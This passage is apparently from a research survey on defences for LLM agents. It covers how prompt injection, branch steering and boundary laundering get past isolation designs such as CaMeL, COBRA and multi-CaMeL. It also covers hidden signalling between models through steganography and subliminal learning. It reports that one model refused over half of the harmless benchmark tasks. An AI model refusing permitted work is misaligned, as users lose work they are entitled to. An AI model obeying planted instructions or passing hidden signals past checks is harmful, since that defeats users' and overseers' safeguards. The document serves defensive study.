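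Garby and colleagues' agent solved about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both had their checks on, partly because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and partly because it can endorse data. Without endorsement, its share of completed runs fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. They report a similar drop for TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules through the programming language Haskell. TypeGuard solved 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, compared with 7 for CaMeL under the same conditions.

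Costa and colleagues' results show where the cost falls. These are the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent makes it much less useful in three of the four workplaces, because it reads untrusted text early on and the policies then allow it to do very little. FIDES recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. In travel, the policies let many tools run even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent lost no performance, while GPT-4o's mistakes with variables held FIDES back.

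Better models reduce this loss in completed tasks. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But better models cannot remove the part of the loss caused by the policies. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. They treat the remaining 56% as the ideal score under their policies, and FIDES with GPT-4o already came close to that.

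### Attackers that adapt

Ma and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues found that attackers with full knowledge of the defence brought attack success back above 90% against many published defences. Ma and colleagues' own automated attacker learns only whether each attempt worked and has six rounds to improve it. It still succeeded in 52% of runs against an undefended GPT-4o-mini and in 28% against the same model behind PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack.

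Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL, which relies on isolation, was the most effective overall, though it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Rewording an injection does not help an attacker against CaMeL because the label on a value does not depend on the value's wording.

Defences that mix fixed rules with a model's judgement fall in between. DRIFT restricts an agent to actions derived from the user's request, but it also uses a language model to judge whether text in the data conflicts with that request. The adaptive attacker more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on each of the three main models, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rates are still low, but an attacker can target the learned judge.

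The same difference appears when an outsider tries to talk an assistant into revealing private facts. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) attacked a defence that consists only of instructions telling the model when to ask for consent. Earlier attacks had extracted at most 3% of the protected items, but new ones that disguised the disclosure as ordinary work, without injected commands, extracted 44% to 76%. Shim and colleagues then moved the decision out of the conversation and into software that intercepts every attempt to write or share data, and leakage fell to 3.3% or less. That software still calls a language model to judge whether a draft reveals a protected record, but this model does not read the outsider's conversation.

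### Agents that operate a computer screen

AgentDojo's tools have names and defined inputs, which makes planning in advance fairly easy. An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots and acts through clicks and keystrokes. It normally looks at the screen before every action, so anything a stranger displays there reaches the planner.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026), the planner never sees the screen. Before the agent acts, the planner writes a complete program with branches for foreseeable situations, such as a browser that is already open or a click that has no effect. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen. A separate isolated call checks the description against a prediction in the plan, such as "Am I on the login page?", and returns true or false. The interpreter then takes the matching branch and clicks at the location the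 quarantined model gives for the button.

These programs are much longer than AgentDojo's, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches compared with about five tool calls and four branches. Roughly half of each program goes unused in any one run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without isolation, the isolated agent completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. They also report that small models improved by up to 19%, which again depends on repeated attempts. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, solved 60 of 339 automatically scored tasks on its own. With isolation and a stronger model as planner, it solved 77 within three attempts and 51 on the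 first.

The strength of the quarantined model had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On one set of 60 tasks, agents using three quite different quarantined models all completed between 65% and 68% within five attempts, while the choice of planner mattered a great deal. A developer who would rather not expose a highly capable model to untrusted content can therefore use a weaker one with little loss of utility. Planning once also uses fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than planning repeatedly. The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as an agent without isolation, while a version built on FIDES used almost 30 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

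### Why branch steering remains possible

A planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for many situations, which gives an attacker far more branches to exploit through branch steering. An attacker who controls part of a page can make it resemble something the plan expects, so the quarantined model gives a false answer and the agent takes a branch meant for another situation.

In a text-based agent, a policy on the tool call might catch the result, but a click gives a policy little information because the same click can open a preview on one page and submit a payment on another. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried two kinds of cross-checking. One compared the quarantined model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to confirm the answer. They found branch-steering attacks that got past each check. Broader checks caught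 more attacks but also blocked more legitimate actions.

The difficulty of such attacks depends on the plan. An attacker may need only one false answer to mislead the agent during a routine step that appears in almost every plan. To steer a task-specific plan, such as a transfer of funds, the attacker has to guess the plan's structure and can need several false answers that are consistent with each other.

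### What COBRA constrains

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem and proposed a defence called COBRA. On 74 attacks, an ordinary agent that looks at the screen before each step failed 67 times (90.5%). Foerster's isolated design, which plans first, failed 65 times (87.8%), so planning first gave almost no protection against these attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the attacks to exploit this weakness, so the figures do not estimate how often it would matter in use.

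COBRA checks the network request that a click produces because the request, unlike the click, has a definite meaning. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner writes its program, and another trusted call attaches permissions to every branch, specifying which sites it may contact, which operations it may perform there, and which values it may send. Ordinary software then compares each outgoing web request or tool call with the permissions of the running branch. An attacker may still push the agent into the wrong branch, but the agent can do only what that branch allows.

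None of the 199 attacks in the full test succeeded against COBRA. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 succeeded. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 runs without an attack.

COBRA needs a description of a website's operations to tell them apart. In one outside benchmark, the user wants to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for sharing code, and the attack tries to add an access key to the user's project. Both requests go to the same site, and without a description of GitLab's operations, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. All 14 attacks that stayed on the permitted site then succeeded. With descriptions, COBRA blocked those 14 and five others that went to different sites. Two more attacks depended on the meaning of text the agent was allowed to post, which COBRA does not check.

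COBRA's checks are deterministic, but a language model, the planner, writes the permissions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct permissions for 30 cases by hand and compared them with the planner's. The planner got 28 right, made one set too strict, and left one loose enough to allow an unauthorised operation. COBRA also does not establish whether the condition for a branch is true, or limit how often the agent repeats a permitted operation. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA cannot enforce a limit on the price.

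The measured effect of COBRA's isolation on task completion depends on the comparison. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, COBRA completed 133 with GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS reading the screen, while UI-TARS alone completed 85, but COBRA had a much stronger model to plan with. When Claude Sonnet 5 filled both roles, COBRA completed 140 tasks, and the same model without isolation completed 184. With Kimi K2.5 the drop was larger, from 152 without isolation to 92 with it. In all these runs COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact. In a smaller test with finer checks switched on, COBRA repeated ten of eleven earlier successes, which suggests that these checks reduce task completion only slightly further.

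### Attackers the benchmarks leave out

In nearly all these tests, the attacker is a person outside the system who can plant text or images where the agent will find them. The attacks are mostly fixed in advance, and even Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker can only reword its text and try again. It does not search an agent's plan for branches it could steer or endorsements it could exploit.

The scoring also misses small leaks, because AgentDojo's code checks only for a particular result, such as a transfer or a sent message. A component that revealed one fact through the order of its tool calls, or by making a run fail, would count as secure. The zeros in the table therefore provide no evidence about residual capacity, on which the strategic confinement argument depends.

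The components in these tests also have no aims of their own. A quarantined model either follows the planted text or ignores it, and nobody has trained it together with the planner or given it a reason to help an outsider. If the model ignores the text, the run still counts as a success for the isolation, even though there was nothing for the isolation to block.

Zingrillo and colleagues ran one small test whose result does not depend on the model being hard to fool. They told an agent to obey any malicious instructions on its screen, and gave it 21 cases in which those instructions led to an unauthorised web request. All 21 requests went out without COBRA's check on web traffic, and none did with it. The agent could still carry out the corresponding legitimate operations with the check in place. This is better evidence about isolation than a low attack success rate on a cautious model. But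 the agent only attempted what the screen told it to, whereas a component with an aim of its own could look for channels the check does not inspect. In the same benchmark, 30 other attacks used such channels, including the protocol for sending email, and only the fixed plan stopped them.

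## Tests of isolated agents that call each other or keep memory

The tests described so far mostly gave one agent one request and then reset everything. Developers also build systems in which an agent hands parts of a task to other agents, or saves results to use days later. A guarantee that holds for one agent handling one request may not hold for these larger systems. Computer scientists had the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to connect machines that each kept secret and public data apart.

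### Secure parts and an insecure whole

An encryption machine might receive two secret bits, *a* and *b*, draw a random bit *r*, and publish *a* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ adds two bits and drops the carry. It also sends *r* to a secret output so that an authorised recipient can decode the message. An outsider who sees only the published bit learns nothing about *a* or *b*, because *r* makes that bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *a* and *b* are.

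A second machine can copy this secret output back into the secret input *b*. The second machine is secure too, since it publishes nothing. But *b* then equals *r*, so the first machine publishes *a* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *r*, which equals *a*.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that noninterference can fail when systems are connected. The failure comes from feedback, where a system's output returns to its own input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

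Another solution is to require a different property of each part. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described restrictiveness, which holds for the whole system whenever it holds for every part. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, offered a simpler property, separability, under which secret and public activity are completely independent. Separability still holds when parts feed back into each other, but it is too strict for an agent because it would also stop the user's trusted request from affecting what happens to an untrusted document.

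These results assume that a secret output connects to a secret input. When one agent calls another, the connection often breaks the equivalent rule for trust, because the second agent receives the first agent's untrusted output as a trusted instruction.

### How one agent's data becomes another's instruction

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates this with three agents, each running its own copy of CaMeL. An orchestrator takes the user's request and calls the other two as tools. One can query a database, and the other can send email and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

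The orchestrator's planner writes a program along these lines before it has seen any data:

```
info    = database_agent("List all job applicants.")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this.", info)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

CaMeL works as intended in the first two agents. Neither planner sees the database's contents, and the attack changes neither plan. The last line joins the summary to an instruction and passes both to the notification agent as one piece of text. That agent treats whatever its caller sends as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

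The researchers call this boundary laundering, because crossing the boundary turns untrusted data into trusted input. They ran CaMeL without policies on tool calls, but policies inside the notification agent would probably not have helped. That agent had no record that the attacker's address came from a database, and its interpreter would have treated the address as part of the user's request.

Isolating each agent separately does stop attacks that must change an agent's plan when that agent reads the data through its own tools. In another test, text planted in public records was meant to make a database agent also query a private database. The attack failed in all five trials because the agent had fixed its plan before it read the text.

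### Why the guarantee does not compose

The paper also argues that the failure is general. It considers agents arranged in a tree, in which each parent calls its children as tools, each child treats its parent as its user, and only the agent at the top deals with the human user. The argument needs an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some request leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.
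2. For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to the first, some request leads the agent to call the first tool with that input, and then the second with an input that depends on the first one's result. The two tools may be the same, and child agents count as tools.

The claim is that such a system lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own.

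To prove it, take an agent *A* with a tool that returns untrusted data. Since the tree contains at least two agents, *A* has a child or a parent.

Suppose *A* has a child, *B*. By the second part of the assumption, some request makes *A* call the tool and then call *B* with an instruction that depends on the tool's result. *B* plans from that instruction, so untrusted data has influenced its plan.

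Suppose instead that *A* has a parent, *P*. By the first part, some instruction *q* makes *A* call the tool and return the result to *P*. By the second part, some request makes *P* send *q* to *A* and then call *A* again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. On the second call, *A* plans from untrusted data that it returned on the first.

The route through the parent is a form of feedback, like the encryption machine's, but the route through the child involves none. Agents can therefore fail even in an arrangement that preserves noninterference between correctly connected machines.

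The assumption is mild, since any agent that can look something up and report it to another agent comes close to meeting it. But the claim establishes only that some request breaks the guarantee, not how often ordinary requests do so or whether the second agent's model will follow the planted text it reads.

### Separating instructions from data

The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. In the applicant example, the last line of the program becomes:

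```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the text in 'summary' to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The receiving planner reads the message but sees only the names of the variables it has to use. Its program fetches their values while it runs, as it would fetch the result of any other tool.

The interpreter enforces two rules, because the orchestrator's planner might put the summary in the message even if told to use the channels properly. The message must not depend on the output of any tool, and every value in the data channel must keep its record of sources and permitted readers when it reaches the next agent.

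The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the top agent's plan, and that plan determines every message the agent might send to a child. Each message determines the child's plan. Replacing every call with the plan it produces, down to the bottom of the tree, gives one large plan that depends only on trusted input. The second rule lets a policy on one agent's tools depend on where another agent found the data.

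Multi-CaMeL still permits branch steering, so untrusted data may determine which of several prepared messages a child agent receives. An attacker can also choose the values in the data channel unless a policy forbids it. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL without such policies, so their results do not show how well the second rule works.

The argument covers only trees of agents, where calls go down and answers come back up. Agents that write to a shared store, or talk as equals, may have no clear point where one gives another an instruction. Even within a tree, a child agent that remembered earlier calls could bring untrusted text from one call into the planning of the next.

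### Results with five models

To measure the problem, the researchers built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces among two to four specialised agents and adds an orchestrator. In the bank, for example, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the account. AgentDojo's pairs of tasks and attacks give 949 attacked runs per model and setting. The table shows percentages, and the task completion figures come from runs without an attack.

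| Model | Attack success, no isolation | Each agent isolated | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no isolation | Each agent isolated | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

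Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without isolation, 0.2% with each agent isolated separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without isolation, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of isolation. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the attacks in this test were fixed in advance, and attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

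The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is about nine runs out of 4,745, which alone would be weak evidence for the repair. But every one of those attacks succeeded through boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL is designed to block, and that is stronger evidence. In one of them, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of a website into its instruction to the Slack agent, which then followed instructions in that text and sent a colleague a malicious link.

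The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost the least from isolation. Moving from no isolation to multi-CaMeL lowered their task completion by about 17 and 21 percentage points, compared with about 50 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash Lite also lost about 21 points, but that was three quarters of the few tasks it could do without isolation. The researchers describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with separate isolation, as generally modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the tasks they could complete under separate isolation.

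Claude Fable 5's scores are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark's setting with attacks. Of the 45 tasks it did not refuse, it completed 91.1% without isolation and 84.4% with either form of isolation. The refusals may also have made the model look harder to attack than it is.

A second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has no planted attacks and uses an orchestrator with four specialist agents to answer questions about industrial equipment. Isolating each agent separately lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for the two strongest.

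Most failures in both benchmarks occurred because an agent had to commit to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator had already written its program, so it used the wrong data without detecting the substitution.

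### Memory between tasks

An agent that saves a note is in effect sending a message to itself. If the note loses the label marking it as untrusted, the agent can treat text from one task as trusted input in the next, even with no second agent involved.

*SPA* illustrates this with an invoice. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember the details. An attacker has altered the invoice to include a false account number and an instruction to the agent. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored invoice, the instruction may change the plan. If the planner sees only a variable name, the agent may still use the false account number and pay the attacker. A system that labels only the data arriving on Tuesday does not detect the attack, because the user's request that day is trustworthy.

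SPA saves each result in three parts: the value, its security label, and a description. The description gives the format of the value, the request that produced it, and the planner's account of what the value means and why it was needed. The planner wrote that account before any tool ran, so the invoice's text could not influence it. On Tuesday, the planner reads only the descriptions. If it decides Monday's invoice is relevant, it adds a step to retrieve the value, which comes back with the label it had on Monday.

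Before anything runs, a checker follows the labels through the whole plan, combining them by Denning's rule. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects a plan that gives it Monday's account number. It also applies a condition's label to every step in the branches that depend on that condition, so an untrusted answer cannot decide whether the agent makes a payment. This prevents the harmful branch steering that multi-CaMeL permits, but it also blocks every legitimate task that needs the same kind of branching.

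The planner gets only one attempt at each request, so error messages cannot carry information from a failed run into a new plan. But it reads the descriptions of the installed tools, so a malicious tool could influence it through its description. An optional mode hides the descriptions from the planner. In this mode, a model invents the tools the task should need, and these are then matched to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs.

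### What SPA measured

SPA's designers divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on results from earlier ones. They planted each attack at the start of the conversation and scored the outcome at the end. All runs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The table leaves out the mode that hides tool descriptions.

| Setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success | Saved results reused when available |
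|---|---|---|---|
| Later planners see stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| Later planners see descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
| Descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

The 0.2% comes from two runs. In both, the checker had rejected the plan but AgentDojo's code wrongly counted the attack as a success, so in effect no attack succeeded with the checks on.

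However, hardly any attacks succeeded with the checks off either, even when later planners could read the stored text. The designers acknowledge that the standard attack only weakly tests delayed attacks, because it was not written to lie dormant in memory. The main argument for keeping labels on stored data is therefore the reasoning in the invoice example. Their test with single requests gives some direct evidence that the checks matter. The checks blocked four attacks that succeeded without them, all on one banking task. With the checks off, those attacks caused three unauthorised transfers and a password change.

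The results are more informative about how much each measure lowers task completion. Hiding stored values from the planner lowered it by only 3.4 points, and the agent could still find what it needed from the descriptions. Enforcing the labels lowered it by another 27 points, and the checker stopped about 45% of runs. Developers who find enforcement too restrictive could still hide the values with little loss in task completion, but the false account number would then get through.

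### Failures that need no intent

None of these attacks required a model to have its own aims or to secretly cooperate with another model. The orchestrator had never seen the planted instruction it passed on, and its program was a reasonable way to carry out the user's request. GPT-5.5's results suggest that the attack is less likely to succeed when a model is better at ignoring planted text, but the label is still missing.

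The same loss can occur in ordinary software between an agent and the outside world. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, describe a payment that one component approves for a merchant listed under a nickname. A second component replaces the nickname with a bank account number and signs the result. If it inserts an attacker's account, the signature is still valid, because it proves who produced the order, not whether the account belongs to the merchant. They propose that each component pass on evidence linking its output to what the previous one approved. Their prototype, built at a security company they founded, blocked all 2,560 simulated attacks, but the attacks covered only the kinds of fault they had listed in advance.

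Developers can also look for lost labels after a run. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents a tool that traces flows of untrusted data through agents' runs, including between sessions through memory. On 400 test scenarios, it detected substantially more of these flows than a tracker modelled on FIDES. The tool works offline, so it cannot stop an action that results from a missing label.

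### When labels accumulate

Keeping every label creates a different problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. Until it is solved, an agent that has a long memory or works with many other agents tends to collect so many restrictions that it can do very little. Engineers saw this in earlier military systems, where some components accumulated so many labels that they had to be exempted from the checks.

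*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how fast this happens. The researchers generated random tasks, typically of 20 tool calls shared among five agents, and labeled some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive information kept the label for the rest of the task. They calculated the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, as a rough measure of how much work a strict policy might block.

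The share depended on how the agents were arranged. With four sensitive calls, it was about five percentage points higher when everything went through a central orchestrator than in the best possible arrangement, because the orchestrator passed labels between agents that had no need to share them. Connecting every agent directly to every other matched the best arrangement, but it requires monitoring 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. No arrangement removed the loss entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels.

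The simulation used no language models and gave each agent a single label for everything it knew. Multi-CaMeL and SPA label individual values and hide them from the planner, so one untrusted document does not restrict all of the agent's later actions. The restriction still applies when a consequential action needs that document's contents. SPA cannot endorse a value as trusted, so if its payment tool requires trusted input, it cannot pay Monday's invoice even when the invoice is genuine.

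## Laboratory studies of learning systems that signal or coordinate

The connected agents in the previous tests failed because software lost a label or because a model followed text that an attacker had planted. Learning systems can also develop signals or coordinate their actions in ways that nobody designed, and researchers have produced both in the laboratory. The studies differ mainly in what the separate systems share: a training objective, an origin in the same model, or only an environment in which each can see what the others do.

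### Systems trained for a joint result

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained small neural networks to cooperate through very narrow channels. (This is Jakob Foerster. The isolated computer-use agent described earlier is by a different Foerster.) One task comes from a riddle about prisoners and a light bulb. One agent at a time enters a room and can leave a switch on or off for the next visitor. All the agents gain if one of them correctly announces that everybody has visited, and all lose if the announcement is wrong. With three agents and no code given to them in advance, every training method found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, and all did far better than agents that had no switch. In the strategy the researchers decoded, the position of the switch recorded whether one or two agents had already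 been in the room.

In another task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. They could send one bit per step, and four bits arrived before the final guess, enough to distinguish ten digits. The most successful agents learned to send the digit in binary. A third task allowed only one bit, which could convey either the digit's colour or whether it was odd or even, and gave a larger reward for the second. The strategic confinement argument depends on the same kind of choice, but here training selects the more valuable bit, so the agents do not have to reason about it.

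The results depended heavily on how the agents were trained. In one method, each agent learned by trial and error from the shared reward. This is difficult because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, so a sender that finds a good signal too early learns to stop using it. In the switch task with four agents, trial-and-error learners that each had their own parameters did no better than agents without a channel. In the digit task, trial and error failed completely. The other method solved both tasks by passing error signals from the receiver's network back into the sender's during training, which gave the sender direct information about how to improve its message.

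A developer who trains two components in the second way gives them a wide channel during training, even if only one bit can cross afterwards. The one-bit limit is therefore weak evidence of how well the components have learned to use the channel.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou et al., 2017), a sender used initially meaningless symbols to direct a receiver to one of two pictures. The symbols acquired meaning as the agents trained on a shared reward. In both studies, the researchers wanted the agents to communicate and built tasks that required it.

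Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that two networks trained together had learned to communicate, though nobody had asked them to. One network turned aerial photographs into street maps, the second turned the maps back into photographs, and training rewarded the pair when the final picture matched the original. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet the restored photographs contained rooftop details that were not visible on the map. The first network had stored them in the map as a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the second had learned to read it.

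A reviewer who checked those maps by eye would have approved them. The training objective rewarded recovering the lost detail, and an image has a great deal of spare capacity, so this could happen without the networks having any aim of their own. A boundary that passed only a yes or no could not have carried that detail. These networks are tiny and old by current standards, so the result may not carry over to language models.

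### Models with a common origin

A trait can pass from one language model to another without any joint reward. Cloud and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the teacher's preference, although its training data never mentioned animals. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe a typical version in which the teacher prefers owls and continues a list with up to ten more numbers, each at most three digits long.

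Every answer had the right format, so a format check could not have caught the signal. The channel is also fairly large, since ten such numbers can carry about 100 bits, and the 10,000 lists in a common version of the experiment can carry about a million bits.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also offered a mathematical explanation. Training moves a model's weights in small steps that make its output more like the training data. If teacher and student began with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, so the student acquires the teacher's preference too.

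Later experiments found that a shared starting point helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models that differ in one respect at a time. They trained control students on numbers that the same base model generated before it had acquired any preference. They counted how many of the other students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. The table shows results for the Pythia family, except in the last row, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

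| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

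Chance cannot explain the results in the lower rows. Where both the weights and the order of the data differed, 5,010 students beat every control, compared with 586 or fewer in 95% of random reshufflings of the results. Most of these effects were small, but one student in that group gained 61 percentage points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so transfer may be weaker in ordinary use.

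Using different base models for teacher and student gave much less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished answers, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. Here the student wrote the text, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when both came from the same model. A preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, even though the researchers had screened the text for references to bears. Removing animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the transfer, which suggests that much of the signal was visible to anyone who inspected the probabilities and not just the text.

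The signal can be harder to find in finished answers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer. The signal lay in the frequencies across thousands of lists, so a reviewer could not have found it in any single list. In OLMo, only 5% to 36% of the transfer remained, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more there.

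*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why transfer usually weakens between models. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's output partly reproduces that shift in the student. The researchers measured such directions for ten traits in two models. Adding a direction to a model most reliably helped it predict the teacher's answers when the answers and the direction came from the same model.

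Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The addition's rank limits how many directions it can change the model in. Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they fine-tuned the whole model. Feng and colleagues argue that this pattern came from the choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. A student model trained at rank 1 on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

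Feng and colleagues report that full fine-tuning transfers preferences when given far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the same in a small Pythia model. The transfer therefore does not require LoRA. Feng and colleagues also found that penalties meant to keep a model close to its original weights made the transfer stronger, so a developer cannot assume that such penalties make training safer.

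Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the student generally showed the trait only when the text around the question matched the text around its training examples. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the model's default introduction was present, as it had been in training, and in 13% when it was missing. The rate before training was 9%. This dependence on context makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to send a signal, but it also makes a signal easy for a tester to miss. Feng and colleagues report that many students gave "Qwen", the name of the base model, as their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

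These experiments concern training, so they do not show a trait passing between the models of a working dual-model agent, which normally do not learn from each other's answers. The risk arises if a developer later trains the planner on records that contain the quarantined model's output. Labels would have controlled how the agent used each answer at the time, but the planner's new weights carry no label recording what it learned from that answer. In the usual experiment, the teacher's preference comes from text in its context, and a prompt injection also acts through text in a model's context. However, the experiments tested preferences for animals, so they do not show whether an attacker's text could pass a harmful aim to a planner in this way.

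### Algorithms that share only a market

Pricing algorithms can coordinate even though each one pursues only its own firm's profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which rival firms repeatedly set prices using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action by trial and error. The algorithms could not send messages, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. At the competitive price, no firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. When a firm cut its price, a period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to the higher level. The result held when costs or demand differed between firms and when the number of firms changed.

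Economists dispute how to interpret such results. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would pay. It also cites work by Abada and Lambin that attributes the high prices to imperfect exploration, meaning that the algorithms try too few alternatives. The punishment phase in Calvano and colleagues' simulations suggests genuine collusion, but *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed.

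Other learning methods often end at competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them in a market where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive region, although some took hundreds of thousands of periods. The seven methods did not include Q-learning, and the firms in Calvano and colleagues' earlier study sold products that customers did not treat as identical, so this is not a failed replication of that study. It does show that repeated learning from profits need not lead to high prices.

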